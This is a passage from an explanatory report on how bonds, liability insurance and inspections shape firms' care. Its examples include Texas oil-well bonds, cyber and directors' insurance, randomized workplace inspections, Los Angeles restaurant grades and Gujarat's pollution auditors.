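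Environmental damage fell sharply after the rule. The number of orphan wells (wells with no solvent owner to plug them) left behind by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent per active drilling rig.

The fall in orphan wells is the most convincing of these results, since it appeared among departing firms just after the year when everyone had to get a bond. The evidence on blowouts is weaker. Boomhower couldn't reliably match them to particular firms, so the estimate compares the whole state before and after June 2001, nine months before the first bonds came due. Firms had a reason to improve early, because a poor safety record would count against them when they applied for cover, but other changes could also have contributed.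 Boomhower checked the commission's other new rules from those two years and found them mostly procedural. Using Louisiana, which had no such rule change, as a comparison reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 per cent.

The bonds were far smaller than the cost of clean-up. Most Texas producers post a single "blanket" bond for all their wells, according to the oil and gas lawyer John McFarland. A firm with ten wells or fewer needed $25,000, and one with 100 or more needed $250,000, which is at most $2,500 a well. Shavell's model suggests that bonds this small should do little. One reason they did more may be that $25,000 was about a year's revenue for some of these firms. Another is that sureties judged each driller's risk. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, explains that premiums depended on a driller's safety record and its ability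 to pay for environmental damage, and that the drillers with the worst records left the market altogether. The bond therefore worked partly as a licence, because sureties screened drillers and had their own money at risk.

### Bonds that cover a fraction of the clean-up

The United States still has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Bonds often cover only a small part of the cost of plugging them. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states, found that the bonds required in 11 of them would not pay for plugging an average orphan well.

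The shortfall on federal land has been especially large. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2019 that companies had posted bonds averaging $2,122 a well. That is about 6 per cent of the $35,000 that the consumer group Public Citizen used as a low estimate of the clean-up cost. Until 2024 a company could cover all its federal wells nationwide with one bond. These bonds covered an average of 295 wells each, at $671 a well, according to Bureau of Land Management figures cited by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

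With bonds this small, a failing company has little reason to plug its wells. A company with a single $25,000 bond and 20 wells that would each cost $50,000 to plug can spend $1 million on the work or let the government claim the $25,000. The surety will demand that money back, but a company with nothing left can't repay it. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020. The companies had estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion and had bought $281 million in bonds.

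Taxpayers pay much of the difference. By the end of 2021, there were at least 15,913 known orphan wells on federal and tribal land, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). Congress has provided $4.7 billion to plug orphan wells nationwide.

Companies that could afford to plug their wells can also avoid doing so by selling them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed hands in a typical year, and wells with little revenue left tended to go to smaller companies. Transferred wells produced about as much as other wells, which does not support the innocent explanation that small firms with low overheads can keep old wells going profitably. Once transferred wells stopped producing, they were 5 percentage points less likely to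 have been plugged five years after the sale. Wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged.

Selling wells to a poorer firm makes the judgment-proof problem worse than a comparison of assets and harm suggests. The seller has the money to clean up, but once the buyer takes over the duty, that money may be out of reach. A regulator can prevent this by refusing to approve a sale until the buyer has posted a bond for the full cost of plugging the wells. Owners also leave some idle wells unplugged in case prices rise, as an industry representative told Texas Public Radio (2025) when Texas was about to adopt a law making companies take more responsibility for inactive wells.

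Coal mining shows the risk of having no outside guarantor. US law lets regulators accept a mining company's own promise to pay for restoring the land, called a self-bond, if the company passes certain financial tests. A self-bond adds no protection in a bankruptcy, because it is a claim on the company that has run out of money. The tests are a poor safeguard, since a fall in coal prices can ruin a company within a few years of its passing them, and its competitors at the same time. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest coal producers, all had self-bonds outstanding when they filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Arch and Peabody replaced theirs with outside guarantees when they emerged from bankruptcy, so the public avoided the worst outcome, but the self-bonds had left it unprotected during the bankruptcies.

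### Do bonds shut out small, careful firms?

The main argument against larger bonds is that they exclude small firms, including careful ones. A surety's premium exceeds the loss it expects because it must also cover the cost of investigating the applicant, and this extra charge burdens small firms most. A surety may also demand collateral from a careful firm because the firm is poor.

In the United States this argument may soon lead to smaller federal bonds. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of a company's leases in a state. In June 2026 it proposed going back to the old amounts. The bureau argued that high bonds tie up money that companies could spend on drilling, and that many small operators can't get them on affordable terms. It acknowledged that lower minimums could weaken the incentive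 to clean up. The higher amounts have had little time to affect behaviour, because the bureau has given companies until June 22, 2027 to bring existing statewide bonds up to the 2024 minimum. Comments closed on August 24, 2026, and the bureau did not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. New Mexico, by contrast, has tightened its rules on old wells, according to a letter from House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2026) opposing the federal proposal.

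The Texas results partly answer the objection. More than 70 per cent of the smallest producers stayed in business through the year of the rule, so being small did not generally prevent a firm from getting a bond. The firms with the worst environmental records left, and new operators took over many of the good wells. Some careful firms probably left too, though Boomhower's figures on departures by size don't separate careful firms from careless ones. A Texas producer with a few wells needed a bond of only $25,000. The same producer would need six times as much for a single federal lease under the 2024 minimum, so a larger number of careful firms might fail to get a bond.

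Going back to the old minimum bond of $10,000 a lease would still leave most of the clean-up cost uncovered. Federal leases average nearly three productive wells, so the old minimum comes to about $3,600 a well, far below the low end of typical plugging costs. A minimum of $150,000 a lease comes to about $54,000 a well, which is within the typical range.

The bureau responds that it can set a low minimum bond and require more from risky operators. It currently requires any operator with more than half of its wells idle to post a bond for the full clean-up cost. This approach would spare careful small firms and concentrate the burden on those most likely to abandon their wells. But it relies on officials to review thousands of bonds and act before an operator runs out of money. The bureau already had the power to raise individual bonds in 2019, when bonds averaged $2,122 a well.

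## When does liability insurance make the insured more careful?

A liability insurer, unlike a surety, normally can't reclaim what it pays, so an insured firm seems to have less reason to take care than a bonded firm or one with no cover. But the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can act as private regulators, and could sometimes do the job better than government. In practice, some insurers have made a dangerous technology safer, while others have paid claims for decades without changing much.

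### Why an insured firm might still take care

Suppose a company stores chemicals in a warehouse (the figures are invented). Each year the warehouse has a 2 per cent chance of a fire that does $10 million of damage to the neighbours. Sprinklers costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance. The company is rich enough to pay for the damage, so without insurance it would buy the sprinklers, which would save it $100,000 a year in expected damages. If an insurer covers all the damage and never checks for sprinklers, the premium is the same with or without them, so the company saves nothing by buying them. The insurer knows this and charges $200,000 a year, enough to cover the claims it expects from a warehouse with no sprinklers.

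This leaves the warehouse company worse off too. With sprinklers, its expected claims would be $100,000 a year, so it could have both the sprinklers and the insurance for $160,000. If an insurer can check the sprinklers for less than $40,000 a year, both sides can gain from a lower premium for warehouses that have them.

An insurer that can't check may instead set a deductible, the amount the company must pay on a claim before the insurance covers the rest. With a $500,000 deductible, halving the risk is worth $5,000 a year to the company, enough to justify a little staff training but not sprinklers. The deductible would have to be $6 million to make the sprinklers worth buying, and the company would then be insured for only $4 million of a $10 million loss.

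Steven Shavell analysed in 1982 how liability insurance affects the incentive to take care. Insurers that can observe how careful policyholders are will tie premiums to it, which preserves the incentive. If they can't observe it, policyholders end up with incomplete cover and keep only part of the incentive. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, note that Shavell found insurance socially desirable despite the moral hazard.

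Even a perfectly informed insurer only brings the warehouse company back to the care it would have taken without insurance. Insurance can improve on that only if the uninsured firm was taking too little care, perhaps because it had too few assets to fear a lawsuit or didn't know how well sprinklers work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such an improvement a "net regulatory effect". Showing this effect is harder than showing that insurers limit the carelessness they would otherwise cause. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI but did not fund the research.

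### How insurers influence their customers

Ben-Shahar and Logue described insurers' methods in a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute. The most basic is the premium. Insurers set it using long application forms, verify some of the answers (for example, by surveying a site before covering it for pollution), and adjust it in later years as claims come in. Unlike a government rule, a discount for safety measures lets the customer choose. A warehouse owner who would find sprinklers unusually expensive to install can pay the higher premium instead.

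Insurers can also teach their customers which precautions work. A factory owner may not know how much each of her precautions reduces the chance of an accident, but an insurer can compare claims from many factories. Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to inspect how the sites are built and how operators dispose of waste. Insurers that cover workplace injuries advise employers on training and workplace layout.

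Insurers can refuse cover or make it conditional on following a safety code. If a customer makes a claim and the insurer then finds an important falsehood in the application, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This saves money, because the insurer can accept most answers unchecked and investigate only the few customers who claim. It also deters lying, but it can't make up for the insurer asking the wrong questions in the application.

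Some precautions also protect people who haven't paid for them. LoJack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, discourages thieves from stealing cars in general, so the buyer gets only part of the benefit and too few drivers buy one. An insurer that covers many of the other cars gains from each device, so it has a reason to offer discounts to drivers who install one. Ben-Shahar and Logue reported that these discounts were often as large as 20 per cent.

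Insurers have a financial reason to reduce danger. Once a customer has paid the premium, every claim the insurer prevents adds to its profit, and an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can undercut its rivals. But in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Avraham and Porat argue that insurers as a group profit from danger, because it sustains demand for their product, and therefore have reason to work together to keep it high. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this, and that insurers direct most of their efforts towards reducing risk.

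### Fire insurers, boilers and crash tests

In the 1890s, fire insurers were paying for buildings burned by a new hazard, electricity. In 1894 they backed the creation of a testing laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours compulsory insurance for AI developers, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the laboratory earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, who lost money if its judgements were wrong. He accepts that it still works well now that manufacturers pay for the tests. He says this is because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they insist on safety.

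Insurers also built the inspection regimes for steam boilers and pressure vessels. Boilers suit inspection because an inspector can find a corroded plate or a stuck valve in time for the owner to repair it before it causes an explosion. Weil gives no explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers, so this example shows that insurers will inspect when it is in their interest, but not how many explosions the inspections prevented.

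Fire insurance mainly covers the policyholder's own building. The owner of a burned factory may lose customers, and perhaps employees or friends, however much the insurer pays. Trout points out that moral hazard is usually weaker with this kind of insurance than with liability insurance, where the injuries happen to someone else. So although Underwriters Laboratories is good evidence that insurers will pay for safety research, it is weaker evidence that liability insurance makes firms careful to avoid injuring others.

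American car insurers, who do pay for harm to others, provide a closer example. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Ben-Shahar and Logue reported that these ratings are often more stringent than the government's and cover more features. The institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who did not choose the car but whose claims the insurers have to pay. A study that Trout cites found that the institute's headlight ratings correlate with nighttime crash rates. A few large insurers can share the cost of a laboratory far more easily than millions of drivers could. But the institute works by getting manufacturers to build safer cars, without having to change how anyone drives.

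Workplace insurance has influenced policyholders' behavior. American employers must compensate workers for injuries on the job regardless of fault, and the states require them to insure against the cost. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied the premium to an employer's injury record, especially at larger firms. Size matters because a company with thousands of workers has enough injuries each year for its record to reflect how careful it is. A bakery with five workers could go ten years without an injury whether or not it was careful.

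### Do insured drivers take more risks?

The best-known evidence that insurance causes harm comes from compulsory car insurance. By 1975, 22 American states required it, and by 1997, 45 did. Cohen and Dehejia used the changes in insurance coverage that these laws produced to study its effect on traffic deaths. Comparing deaths in places with more and fewer insured drivers would be misleading, because people may buy insurance where the roads are dangerous. The study covered all the states from 1970 to 1998, except for states and years with "no-fault" rules, which limit drivers' right to sue each other.

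The laws reduced the share of motorists without insurance by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per cent. Each percentage-point reduction led to about 2 per cent more traffic deaths, or 26 a year in an average state. At that rate, a typical law would have raised deaths by about 5 per cent.

This effect is surprisingly large. If the 1 per cent of drivers who bought insurance because of a law had previously caused 1 per cent of deaths, they would have had to cause three times as many to raise the total by 2 per cent. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who avoid buying insurance may well be more dangerous than average, in which case their behaviour would have had to change less. But when they compared deaths before and after the laws, they found no clear increase, and the estimate changed sign depending on the period and on whether they allowed for how states enforced the laws. They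 explain this by arguing that people who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and drove more carefully, which offset some of the harm. When they used only the years close to each law, the main result had the same direction but could have been due to chance.

Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that no-fault limits on lawsuits raised deaths by about 6 per cent. Other researchers have disagreed, and Trout says the extensive literature on no-fault laws contains no conclusive evidence that they increase accidents. Car insurance probably makes some drivers less careful, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

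Car insurers used to have little evidence of how a customer drove, apart from past crashes and traffic offences. Monitoring devices now provide much more. In one American study that Trout describes, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and they became 30 per cent safer still when monitored. The study shows that drivers respond when an insurer can observe and reward their driving. But all these drivers were insured with or without the device, so it doesn't show that they drove better than they would have with no insurance.

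### Directors' insurance

Nearly all American public companies buy insurance that pays when shareholders sue their directors and officers. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, the law professors Baker and Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business. They found that these insurers do not insist on good management, even though they lose money when executives misbehave and have far larger customers than car insurers do. According to Insurance Journal's 2007 report on the findings, the insurers neither require nor provide measures to prevent losses, and they let insured companies choose their own lawyers after a claim.

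Baker and Griffith attribute this partly to who buys the insurance. Managers choose the policy for self-serving reasons and pay for it with the company's money. They have little reason to choose an insurer that will supervise them, even if shareholders would benefit.

In a companion study, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), Baker and Griffith found that underwriters do consider how a company is governed, but give more weight to "culture" and "character" than to the formal structures academics usually study. This is close to personal trust, since the underwriter is judging what sort of people the executives are. It also gives executives little to work on, because a company can't improve its executives' character as easily as it can install sprinklers to earn a discount. These judgements probably don't have much effect on the price either. *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on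 Baker and Griffith's later book, summarises their findings as showing that premiums do not vary with risk.

In *Changing Guards*, Verstein (2022) offers a different explanation, that insurers tolerate even very bad governance because they expect to keep the customer and recoup their losses in later years. Verstein proposes making companies change insurers periodically, so that each insurer has to care about what happens while it provides cover.

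### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers the cost of hacking and data breaches, including lawsuits by people whose data hackers have stolen. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) concluded that insurers' efforts had largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks.

Most insurers assess a company with a long questionnaire. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity beyond a password, even if the system is badly set up or doesn't cover every account. Because insurers learn so little from the answers, they base most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that pays for better security may get no discount. Closer inspection would help, but customers and brokers want a simple process, and an insurer that insists on more may lose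 the business to a competitor.

Insurers also lack good evidence about which defences work. For many years American companies had no duty to report most kinds of attack, and insurers' own claims records often don't show which defences were in place. After an attack, the insurer supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, and they sometimes don't want such details written down or shared, because opponents could use them in court. This secrecy may reduce what the insurer pays for that attack, but it makes later attacks harder to prevent.

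A liability insurer can cut its costs either by reducing harm or by making it harder for victims to win their claims, and it will tend to do whichever is cheaper. Trout considers this the most serious way that regulation by insurance can fail. Trout cites research on insurance against employee claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid being sued and did much less to promote a healthy workplace.

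Cyber insurers have made money in most years. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion of insured losses, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims. Exclusions and low limits on catastrophic losses helped to protect them. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, the insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. To stay in business, an insurer has to predict its customers' average losses and be able to raise prices when it underestimates them. It can do both without making any of its customers safer. Insurers may even increase the risk of attacks by paying ransoms, which, as Avraham and Porat point out, help to finance further attacks.

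### Why prevention often doesn't pay the insurer

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in a 2022 article that insurers seldom reduce danger below what it would have been without insurance. One of their reasons, which Trout accepts, is that a competitive market can make prevention unprofitable.

Suppose the warehouse's insurer could spend $150,000 to redesign the storage area and cut expected claims by $100,000 a year. The work would pay for itself in 18 months, but the policy lasts only 12. When it expires, a rival can offer the safer warehouse a premium $100,000 lower. Whether or not the first insurer matches the offer, it loses $50,000 on the redesign. The warehouse company could pay for the redesign itself, and would have good reason to if it knew about the savings. The problem is therefore greatest for research and advice that customers would not think of buying.

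Insurers have other reasons not to invest in their customers' safety. A customer that becomes much safer may stop buying insurance. A fire precaution also protects the building next door, which another company may insure. And if an insurer takes on serious safety work and does it carelessly, courts can hold it liable for the resulting injuries, so it may prefer not to get involved.

Abraham and Schwarcz also objected to counting deductibles among the insurers' tools, because a deductible is an absence of insurance. The warehouse example supports them, since the $6 million deductible works only by leaving the company mostly uninsured. Trout replies that even small deductibles can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour.

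If Abraham and Schwarcz are right about competition, Verstein's plan to rotate directors' insurers would have a drawback. An insurer that had to leave after a few years would have more reason to turn away a badly run company, but less reason to invest in improvements that take longer than that to reduce losses. Monopoly insurers don't have this problem, and Trout cites research, including a study of Swiss housing insurance, indicating that they invest more in preventing losses.

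### Where insurers have the most to add

Trout first considers what would go wrong without insurance, because an insurer can't improve on a firm that already takes proper care. A firm may take too little care because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, or because it expects the government to rescue it. Its managers may ignore disasters that have never happened to them, or plan only for the next few quarters. Firms may also spend too little on safety research because rivals can copy the results. A premium can help with several of these problems, since it turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill the firm has to pay this year.

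On this reasoning, insurance adds little when the likely victims are customers who can see the danger, because they will pay more for a safer product. It adds most for rare accidents that cause more than about $100 million of harm to outsiders, such as a major oil spill. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews broadly fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless and at best made them slightly more careful, while cover for catastrophic pollution, including oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced that pollution.

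Trout then asks whether an insurer would make the effort to reduce the insured's risk. Visits from an engineer are worthwhile for a large business with a large policy, but not for a household. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. The harm also has to appear soon enough for the insurer to respond. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, too late for higher premiums to prevent the exposure, and by then an insured firm might no longer exist. Strict liability helps too, because a firm that must pay whether or not it was careless has less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness.

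Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can be quite effective. The American nuclear insurers, for example, employ engineers who inspect the plants. Nearly all the most prominent successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to put pressure on a careless member. They also keep the savings from any safety research.

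The framework explains the known cases well, but Trout built it from many of those cases and acknowledges that it needs more empirical testing. The record of mutuals is especially hard to interpret, because firms that agree to share losses with their competitors may already have been unusually careful. Insurers are reluctant to cover the accidents for which Trout thinks they could do the most good. When a danger is new and potentially catastrophic, they have few past losses to learn from and often respond by leaving the market. If the damage could exceed everything the insurer owns, the insurer is itself judgment-proof, and Weil concedes that it then has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

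The successes and failures suggest that insurance is most likely to make a firm more careful when:

- the firm would otherwise neglect the danger, because it couldn't pay for the harm or doesn't understand the risk;
- the insurer knows which precautions work and can check them cheaply, as it can with a boiler but usually not with a company's computer security;
- the price or availability of cover depends on what the insurer finds, and the people who make decisions about safety bear the cost;
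- the insurer keeps enough of the savings to pay for inspections and research, because it has few competitors, shares the expense with them or belongs to its customers;
- preventing harm costs the insurer less than contesting claims or keeping evidence out of court.

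## Do inspectors and private auditors tell the truth?

An insurer that gives a warehouse a discount for its sprinklers relies on someone's report that the sprinklers work. Sureties and licensing boards often rely on inspection reports too. Inspection can fail because it doesn't change how anyone behaves or because the inspector doesn't report honestly. Researchers have run field experiments on both problems, and the clearest evidence on honesty comes from factories in western India.

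### Safety inspections at work

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random from dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the firms inspected this way with 409 similar firms that had not had a random inspection. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, and the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period in the study. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace just after someone has been hurt there. Injuries usually fall back after such a spike whether or not an inspector comes, so comparing injuries before and after these visits would overstate the effect of inspections.

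The researchers counted claims on employers' injury insurance, because employers' own injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller records, so its logs can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace is no more dangerous. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

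Levine told a congressional subcommittee in 2012 that the inspections had done no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Employment, payroll and sales did not fall detectably either, though the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a drop of 8 per cent. The average inspection saved about $33,000 in claims over five years. Levine estimated the full saving to employers and their insurers at $98,000 to $197,000, but that figure depends on a survey in which executives estimated the indirect costs of an injury.

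Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the Department of Labor rated its causal evidence only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected firms.

The same three researchers later studied a true lottery that federal inspectors used to choose among workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces. Each inspection cut injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by about 4 per cent, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research. If inspections had no effect, a result at least this strong would arise by chance 7 per cent of the time.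 An inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because within three years inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that lost the lottery. Inspections probably make workplaces safer, but by less than the California study suggested.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

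An inspector's findings may have more influence if customers can see them. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without displaying the results. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card to put in its window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

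Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that scores rose by 4.4 points in cities that made restaurants display their hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and lowered it by 1 per cent at those with a C.

Scores might also have risen because inspectors became more lenient. Once customers care about grades, an inspector who turns an 89 into a 90 does the owner a valuable favour. Jin and Leslie therefore looked for evidence that did not come from inspectors. They found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California, and concluded that kitchens had become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades.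 *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's finding in 61 per cent of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues had used the 20 per cent figure to plan their own trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. When they collected more years of data to see why Los Angeles had shown such a clear effect, they traced it instead to one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which had struck the south of the state just before grading began. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the peak, so they showed the outbreak's decline but not its rise. Northern California had no such outbreak, which made it a poor comparison.

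Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet reported salmonella cases there fell by 41 per cent in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found the same apparent effect of grading.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall elsewhere in Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such an effect should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, whereas Jin and Leslie's method detects it across Southern California in the first quarter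 of 1998. This timing is implausible because, by Jin and Leslie's own figures, most Los Angeles restaurants had no grade card for most of that quarter. The outbreak is the better explanation, and the 20 per cent figure is not good evidence for grading.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. But without the hospital data, there is much less reason to think the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. Grades can also be unreliable even when inspectors show no favouritism. Ho's earlier article *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), based on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable.

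### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Checking whether an inspector is honest requires measuring the same thing again. Researchers did this at hundreds of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator.

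The audit system had strict rules. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

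Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to new rules, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
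- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

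Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' readings with independent ones from the same plants. The first two rows of the table cover all the pollutants in the comparison and are calculated from the study's estimates. The last two cover only particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney gases, and show how many readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. An auditor inventing a reading might choose one in this range because it would be legal but not suspiciously low.

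| Share of readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to re-measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to re-measurement | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7 per cent of particulate readings as over the limit, when 59 per cent were. They also failed to identify some very clean plants, probably because inventing an ordinary reading cost less than measuring a good one. Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

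The new rules changed how auditors reported rather than attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that hired them directly. A licensing board that vetted these firms for good character would not have removed the cause of the false reports, whether it approved or rejected them all.

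The plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. For plants whose waste water received no further treatment after discharge, a fall of that size in one common measure of organic pollution would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

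Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because moderate polluters had little to fear from honest reporting. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent for readings more than ten times the limit. The average reduction also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings nearly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues had evidence that these readings were genuine.

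The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but there are some clues. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Under the old rules, auditors also became more accurate after the colleges re-measured one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

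Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warned that the results might fade beyond two years, for example if the people doing the re-measuring began to collude with the auditors.

### When inspectors choose where to go

The Gujarat regulator also had its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment, run at the same time, that doubled the rate of inspection at some plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The study covered 960 plants, according to the research centre J-PAL, and those that received the extra visits complied only slightly more often.

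The added inspections probably went to the wrong plants. When inspectors were free to choose, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model of the regulator's choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about which plants polluted most. According to the 2014 working-paper version of their study, the added inspections cost a plant only about half as much as ordinary ones, because they were less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

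Inspectors who can choose which factories to visit can also take bribes to stay away. The two Gujarat experiments suggest that having someone else re-check a random sample of inspectors' reports could reduce this risk. Inspectors could still use their judgement to focus on the worst polluters, but they couldn't be sure which false reports would go unchecked.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could go to another. Many investors relied on the ratings, and regulations barred some institutions from holding securities without high ratings, so a triple-A rating was worth a great deal to the bank.

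The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that credit rating agencies had been essential to the crisis. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of those securities. The commission blamed faulty computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight.

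Some of these errors may have been honest, because many people with no ratings to sell also failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. But research cited in the 2013 Gujarat paper suggests that commercial pressure also contributed. At one agency, the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team handling new business, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

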